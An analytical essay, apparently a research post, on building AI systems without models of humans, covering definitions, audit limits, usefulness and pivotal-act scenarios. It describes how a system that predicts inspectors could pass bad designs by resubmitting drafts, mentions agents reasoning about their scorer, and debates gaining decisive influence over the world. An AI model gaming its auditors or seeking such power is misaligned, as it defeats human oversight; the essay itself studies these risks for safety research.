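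To avoid mistreating simulated minds, builders only have to make sure the system never runs a detailed simulation of one. For example, they could limit a transit planner to a dozen stored numbers per passenger, without worrying about how well those numbers predict passengers' behavior. A ban on reasoning about minds would also work, provided it covered animals and invented creatures as well as people.

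Unexpected agents are a problem for every definition, since a system that never thinks about agents can still contain one.

### Limits tied to a purpose

A useful definition of human-independence should therefore name a purpose and set a limit that suits it. For example, suppose again that in the invented transit case one design in five is good and the inspectors pass 90% of the good ones. If the builders want at least 70% of the designs that pass to be good, they can let at most 9.6% of bad designs pass, compared with 5% for a system that has no information about the inspectors.

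That allows little knowledge of the inspectors. A system that could predict their verdicts perfectly would slightly exceed the limit if it wrote just two drafts of each bad design and submitted whichever would pass. But the limit doesn't restrict what the system knows about commuters.

A limit meant to make bugs harmless would instead count any information in the system about what people want or fear, whether or not it affected the designs. A planner could easily meet the audit limit but exceed this one, so a single score for human-independence would be misleading.

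### The case for one strict rule

Limits that depend on degree are weak in practice because people will ask for exceptions. Suppose a transit company asks to give its planner a summary of past complaints, which raises the share of bad designs that pass from 5% to 5.75%. The chance that a passing design is good falls only from 82% to 80%, so hardly anyone would refuse. After ten such exceptions, each raising the share of bad designs that pass by the same proportion, 20% of bad designs will pass and a passing design will have only a 53% chance of being good, though no single decision was obviously bad. A rule that the planner gets no such material is much harder to weaken this way.

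A strict rule may also be easier to check, for the reason Garrabrant gave in his conversation with Shah. He wrote in a comment that the rule only has to permit enough good behaviour to get the world through the period of greatest danger. His example was a system that thinks only about how to make better transistors, scanners or quantum computers. Another commenter suggested that such a rule might help because deception should be easier to notice in a subject that doesn't involve people. In such a subject, deceiving the judge is very different from mastering the subject, whereas honest ways of dealing with people shade gradually into dishonest ones.

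The strict rule could also make safety measures less likely to fail together. One commenter imagined three measures that each work in 60% of accidents, any one of which is enough to prevent disaster. Together they prevent disaster in about 94% of accidents (1 − 0.4³) if their failures are independent, but in only 60% if they always fail together. Methods that all depend on the same model of human values could well fail together, so a method that uses no such model would add protection. The commenter thought builders might get a similar benefit by having a system look for models whose failures are uncorrelated.

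The best objection to a strict rule is that it might make human models harder to see. A commenter pointed out that competitive systems may need some human modelling. If so, strong pressure to reduce it could produce systems that model people less overall, but whose remaining modelling is mostly implicit and hard to understand. A participant who liked the idea of permitted and forbidden topics admitted that nobody knows how to formalise it.

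These arguments seem to support a strict rule for day-to-day operation, with the limits for each purpose determining where to set it. Speed limits work in a similar way. Danger rises smoothly with speed, but the police enforce a single number, which engineers choose based on the road.

### Five tasks

The definitions also differ in what they let a system do, as the next table shows for five tasks. The column on information held gives a rough amount because that definition does not specify a threshold.

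| Task | Physics-only | Convergence | Alternate-universe test | Information held about people | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Almost none | Allowed |
| Designing a protein | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Little | Allowed |
| Designing a faster processor | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Forbidden, apart from small pieces | Some | Allowed with a fixed specification |
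| Planning the transit system | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Forbidden | A good deal | Allowed with fixed targets |
| Writing an advertisement | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Forbidden | A great deal | Forbidden |

Theorem proving is the easiest case. The physics-only definition leaves unclear whether a theorem prover qualifies, because a prime number is not a physical entity even though physicists state their laws in mathematics. To pass the alternate-universe test, the builders could supply axioms, a proof checker and randomly generated statements. They would have to leave out the existing library of theorems, which reflects what mathematicians find interesting and what kind of proof they can follow. Without it, the system could not tell which true statements are worth proving, and its proofs might be unreadable. A mathematician could still give it a statement to prove and use the answer.

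Protein design fails the alternate-universe test because atoms that obeyed the Bohr model would not form the same molecules. davidad would accept this result, since biochemistry is one of the subjects he wants to keep from the system. But the test is too strict here for most of the six purposes. An enzyme that breaks down plastic has nothing to do with what anyone thinks. Even a medicine that has to fit a human receptor need not involve a human model, because the receptor's shape is not a preference, judgement or behaviour. Painkillers are harder to classify because whether they work depends on what patients feel.

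Under the reasoning definition, a system could do only part of the work of producing a processor. It could arrange circuits to run a given set of programs as fast as possible within a power limit, but it couldn't discuss with engineers how much speed they would give up for a cheaper chip. One researcher said he would also expect a fully capable system to buy land for the factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. People would have to do those tasks themselves. The convergence definition would allow the concept of a transistor but might exclude the chip's instruction set, which is a human convention much like a pawn in chess.

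The transit planner can work from journey counts and a travel-time target, but the counts don't include the reasons for people's choices. Suppose few passengers use an underpass because it frightens them at night. A planner that isn't allowed to reason about people has only the low count to work from, and might close the underpass or send more buses to it. The builders have to notice the problem and add a rule about lighting.

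Most people would want a definition of human-independence to exclude advertising, but the convergence definition allows most of it, because a capable observer would probably form the concepts "person", "money" and "want". A copywriting system might lack the concept "funny", but it could still learn which phrases make people buy, so the definition gives very little protection.

### Replacing the people with well-intentioned aliens

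Garrabrant's substitution test applies to the method for training or running a system. In 2021 he said that the best version of iterated amplification should work as well, or almost as well, if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the humans in it. He understood the method's purpose as solving a problem safely by breaking it into smaller ones, which should not require a human if the problem is in physics.

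This test is easier to pass than davidad's because it replaces only the helpers with aliens. An alien could break down the design of a protein or a processor using measurements from real laboratories. Self-play in chess passes trivially because it has no helpers. Training on people's ratings of an advertisement fails because alien ratings would produce advertisements that appeal to aliens.

Donald Hobson objected that aliens wouldn't understand English, so amplification must get its understanding of English from the humans inside it. He also thought that these humans supply values so obvious that nobody states them. If someone asks for two strawberries on a plate, the humans in the system make sure that the strawberries arrive without the world being destroyed. Garrabrant partly agreed. He thought the people in the system provide the basics of human values, but most of the value comes from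 the people who use the system and decide what to ask it.

For social problems, he proposed that humans supply facts about society and that the aliens alone break problems down. He warned that he might be wrong about this and that the social case was more complicated than the physical one.

The test shows whether a method depends on anything specific to humans, but not what a system will learn from the humans who carry it out. Even if aliens could oversee a physics system well, process feedback from human engineers would still leak information about them. A method that passes is a good candidate for further work on stopping such leaks, but there is no point in trying to stop them in a method that fails, because it relies partly on the leaked information.

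### How much a useful system has to know

Shah's main objection to the whole approach concerns usefulness. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of possibilities, so the number of bits required is

log₂(possible behaviours / acceptable behaviours).

He argues that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits of information about people's goals, interpret them correctly and act sensibly under the remaining uncertainty. But a system with that much information understands people very well and can model them, perhaps implicitly. Builders who withhold the information to avoid the hazards cap what the system can do. He compares Siri, which he took to be mostly rule-based, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

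Suppose a city has a trillion possible transit networks, of which a thousand would be acceptable to its residents. Finding an acceptable one takes about 30 bits of information. Suppose also that one network in a million meets a travel-time target, including all the acceptable ones. The target then supplies about 20 bits, and a planner that picks at random from the networks that meet it has a one in a thousand chance of picking an acceptable one. The remaining 10 bits concern things the target left out, such as whether a route runs through a cemetery or whether the stations have lifts.

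Shah applied the same reasoning to other safety methods that seem to avoid human models. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists several, including impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires. A general preference for low-impact plans provides a few bits of information. Shah worried that if the penalty were strong enough to prevent every catastrophe, the system would base every decision on those few bits and never do anything. He thought these methods seem to avoid human models only because their supporters argue that they are safe without addressing whether they are useful.

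#### Few bits for narrow tasks

One reply, partly a reconstruction, is that a narrow task needs few such bits and that people can hold most of them. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a theorem prover needs no bits about people beyond those in the choice of theorem. In the transit example, the builders could supply the missing 10 bits as ten more rules, each excluding half of the remaining networks. The planner would get a ban on digging in certain places and would not need the information that anyone is buried there. Shah himself said that a system trained to make better transistors would mostly learn about transistors, even with a human in the loop.

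The bits that select a good network are also different from the bits that would help a planner manipulate officials. A planner would learn almost nothing about how to win an argument from a list of places where it may not dig. The reply is therefore fairly strong when the purpose is an independent audit or distance from manipulation. It is weaker when the concern is bugs, because a bug that made the planner pursue the opposite of its rules would make it dig where people least wanted it to.

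An audit checks whether a system's output matches what people want. Shah argued that any system that passes must therefore have some information about what people want, which is a kind of human model. This is true in the wide sense of the term, but an audit stays informative as long as the system got that information from the rules and not from the auditor's reactions.

The reply requires somebody to think of the ten rules. If the builders find them by rejecting bad networks, the process starts to select for networks whose faults the builders miss, as any cycle of audits and debugging does. Writing rules by hand is hopeless for a task with thousands of unstated requirements, such as running a household.

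### Difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant concede

Kumar and Garrabrant had already listed four reasons why avoiding human models is hard. Their worry about usefulness goes beyond any one task. Even if a system completely solved theorem proving, or the manufacture of objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how anyone would use that to bring about a better future. Giving a few people, or everyone, access to a very powerful system that doesn't encode anyone's values does not ensure that their values prevail.

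Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that written specifications are fragile, because people usually leave out things they care about. Researchers have responded by giving machines vaguer instructions and leaving them to work out the details. But Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could turn "plan a good network" into a precise objective without modelling people to work out what they mean by "good". If human models are banned, people have to write the precise objective themselves. Engineers already write detailed specifications for bridges and enzymes, so the extra work there may be small.

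#### Implicit human models

A human model is implicit if nobody built it in and it has no obvious label. A system can learn about people from the state of the world as well as from text. If a planner sees a railway bend sharply around a cemetery, it can infer that someone thought the detour worth paying for. Shah and his colleagues have studied how AI systems could deliberately use such traces to learn what people want. Shah was more hopeful about this approach than about impact measures, because the state of the world shows which large changes people welcome and which they avoid. The same traces can also reveal information about people to a system whose builders want it to be ignorant of them.

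Human models can also enter through the builders' choices. A program that measures side effects has to ignore some changes, such as the time on the clock or the exact position of every air molecule. One commenter observed that researchers choose which changes to ignore largely by what people value. He suggested using fundamental physics as a benchmark. A researcher would compare a proposed measure with one stated purely in physical terms, and each difference would show where human concerns might have entered. The physics-only definition seems much more useful as a benchmark of this kind than as a rule for building systems.

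Another commenter doubted that researchers could find all of these places, because people are very bad at noticing when they have mistaken a feature of their own understanding for a feature of the world. He thought that if a system appeared to have no human model, its builders had probably missed one. He preferred to build systems that can cope with human influence.

He is probably right about complete absence, but not every implicit model is dangerous. A program that ignores the position of air molecules has inherited a human choice, but it is hard to see how that choice would help it deceive an inspector. For each leak, the builders have to ask which of the six purposes it endangers. They can often answer this even if they cannot list every leak.

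#### The advantage of copying people

The remaining difficulty is that human models may produce better systems. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers may want to replicate parts of human thinking, and that those parts may carry information about preferences that is hard to separate out.

Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about how much there is to copy. Shah thought that each bit of good decision-making that developers specify speeds up a system's learning, and that amplification is the extreme case because people supply so many bits. Garrabrant thought that people's ideas of how an ideal reasoner should decide might be about as useful as how they actually decide. If so, developers could build in some of those ideas and copy much less information about people. Shah disagreed, but neither was confident.

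### The record of systems that learn without human text

AlphaFold is the standard example of valuable science done without human text. It learned from protein sequences and from structures that experimenters had measured over decades, so it depended heavily on human work, but its data describe molecules. The protein language models that Maiwald and colleagues studied in 2026 also learned from sequences. Engineers now train controllers for walking robots and racing drones largely in simulated physics. AlphaZero needed only the rules of its games.

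For each of these systems, either a program can produce as much experience as the system needs and score the results, or the answers already exist in nature. Hobson made the similar observation in 2021 that whatever such methods achieve in practice is easy to do by brute force with unlimited computing power. For example, a program could play perfect Go by working through every possible game, and self-play is a shortcut. Garrabrant imagined using such systems for science by turning problems like the design of a quantum computer into mathematical questions, but he didn't know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

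The general-purpose models that lead in mathematics and much of science in 2026, by contrast, learned first from enormous amounts of human text and then from further training, often on problems whose answers a program can check. They can read a vague question, find the relevant literature and explain their results, and no system trained without human text comes close to that range of abilities.

Shah predicted something like this in his conversation with Garrabrant. Garrabrant suggested that if nobody had ever worried about AI safety, developers would have built systems that simply solve problems, which is closer to what he wanted than most safety proposals are. Shah replied that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down an objective. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right.

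Human-independent training has proved feasible for some narrow tasks, including a few of great value. Training on human text is the fastest known way to produce a broad range of abilities. This doesn't rule out other ways, because developers have put far more money and effort into models that learn from text. It is also unclear how much the text contributes to these models' mathematical ability, as opposed to their ability to understand the question. Finding out would require comparing them with an equally expensive system trained only on formal proofs, and no such comparison exists.

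The record provides very little evidence about safety. AlphaFold only outputs the shapes of molecules, so it has no opportunity to deceive its operators, and its good behaviour is poor evidence about a human-independent system that could plan and act. Misbehaviour by models trained on human text is also hard to interpret. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated reasoned about the program that would score them, but they were also more capable and had more freedom to act than any system trained without human text. Either difference could matter more than the text.

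### Whether such a system could do enough good

A system without human models might be safe but matter little if other developers soon build more capable systems that do model people. Shah thought the research would matter only in a narrow set of futures, including one where strong global coordination stops everyone from building the most useful systems too early. He guessed that most people were pessimistic about that kind of coordination.

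In the other scenario, a single developer gets far ahead of the rest and uses its system for a pivotal act, an action that removes most of the danger from later AI. Shah's concern was that the system would have to help a small group gain decisive influence over the world without considering how society would respond, since considering that would require modelling people. The operators would therefore have to devise the plan themselves, and the system could contribute only some narrow power, such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly hard, though he said his only argument was intuition.

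The participants in the 2021 discussion argued over whether a technology alone could give its owner a large strategic advantage. Ben Pace suggested imagining the first person to invent nuclear weapons in 1800, and thought he could tell several stories in which advanced technology did this. Shah doubted it would be easy for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Hobson said that even with a magic map that destroyed any city he pressed on, he couldn't see how to take over the world, with or without massive casualties. Pace agreed that the nuclear story was unethical, and thought a better approach might be to provide so much value that one ends up in charge of how things go.

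Joe Collman raised a problem that seems more serious. A developer who gained such influence would still have to make the world safe from other AI systems, and new weapons or factories don't do that. Garrabrant's plan to run simulated people at least addresses this problem, but it needs technology far beyond anything that exists.

Garrabrant thought there was a small but non-negligible probability that systems without human models could save the world, and that this was enough to justify research. Shah would bet against it, but hesitated to put his confidence at 99%. He preferred to work on methods close to current practice that he thought might cut the risk in half. Garrabrant suspected that people had done little work on the idea because he had no concrete plan to offer when they asked what to do instead.

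Shah did support a modest version of the idea, which was to steer AI development towards tasks that need little human modelling, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. Developers could do this without a pivotal act or a precise definition, since a rough ranking of tasks is enough to decide which products to build first. They would lose the profits from advertising, and competitors who didn't share their concern could still take that business.
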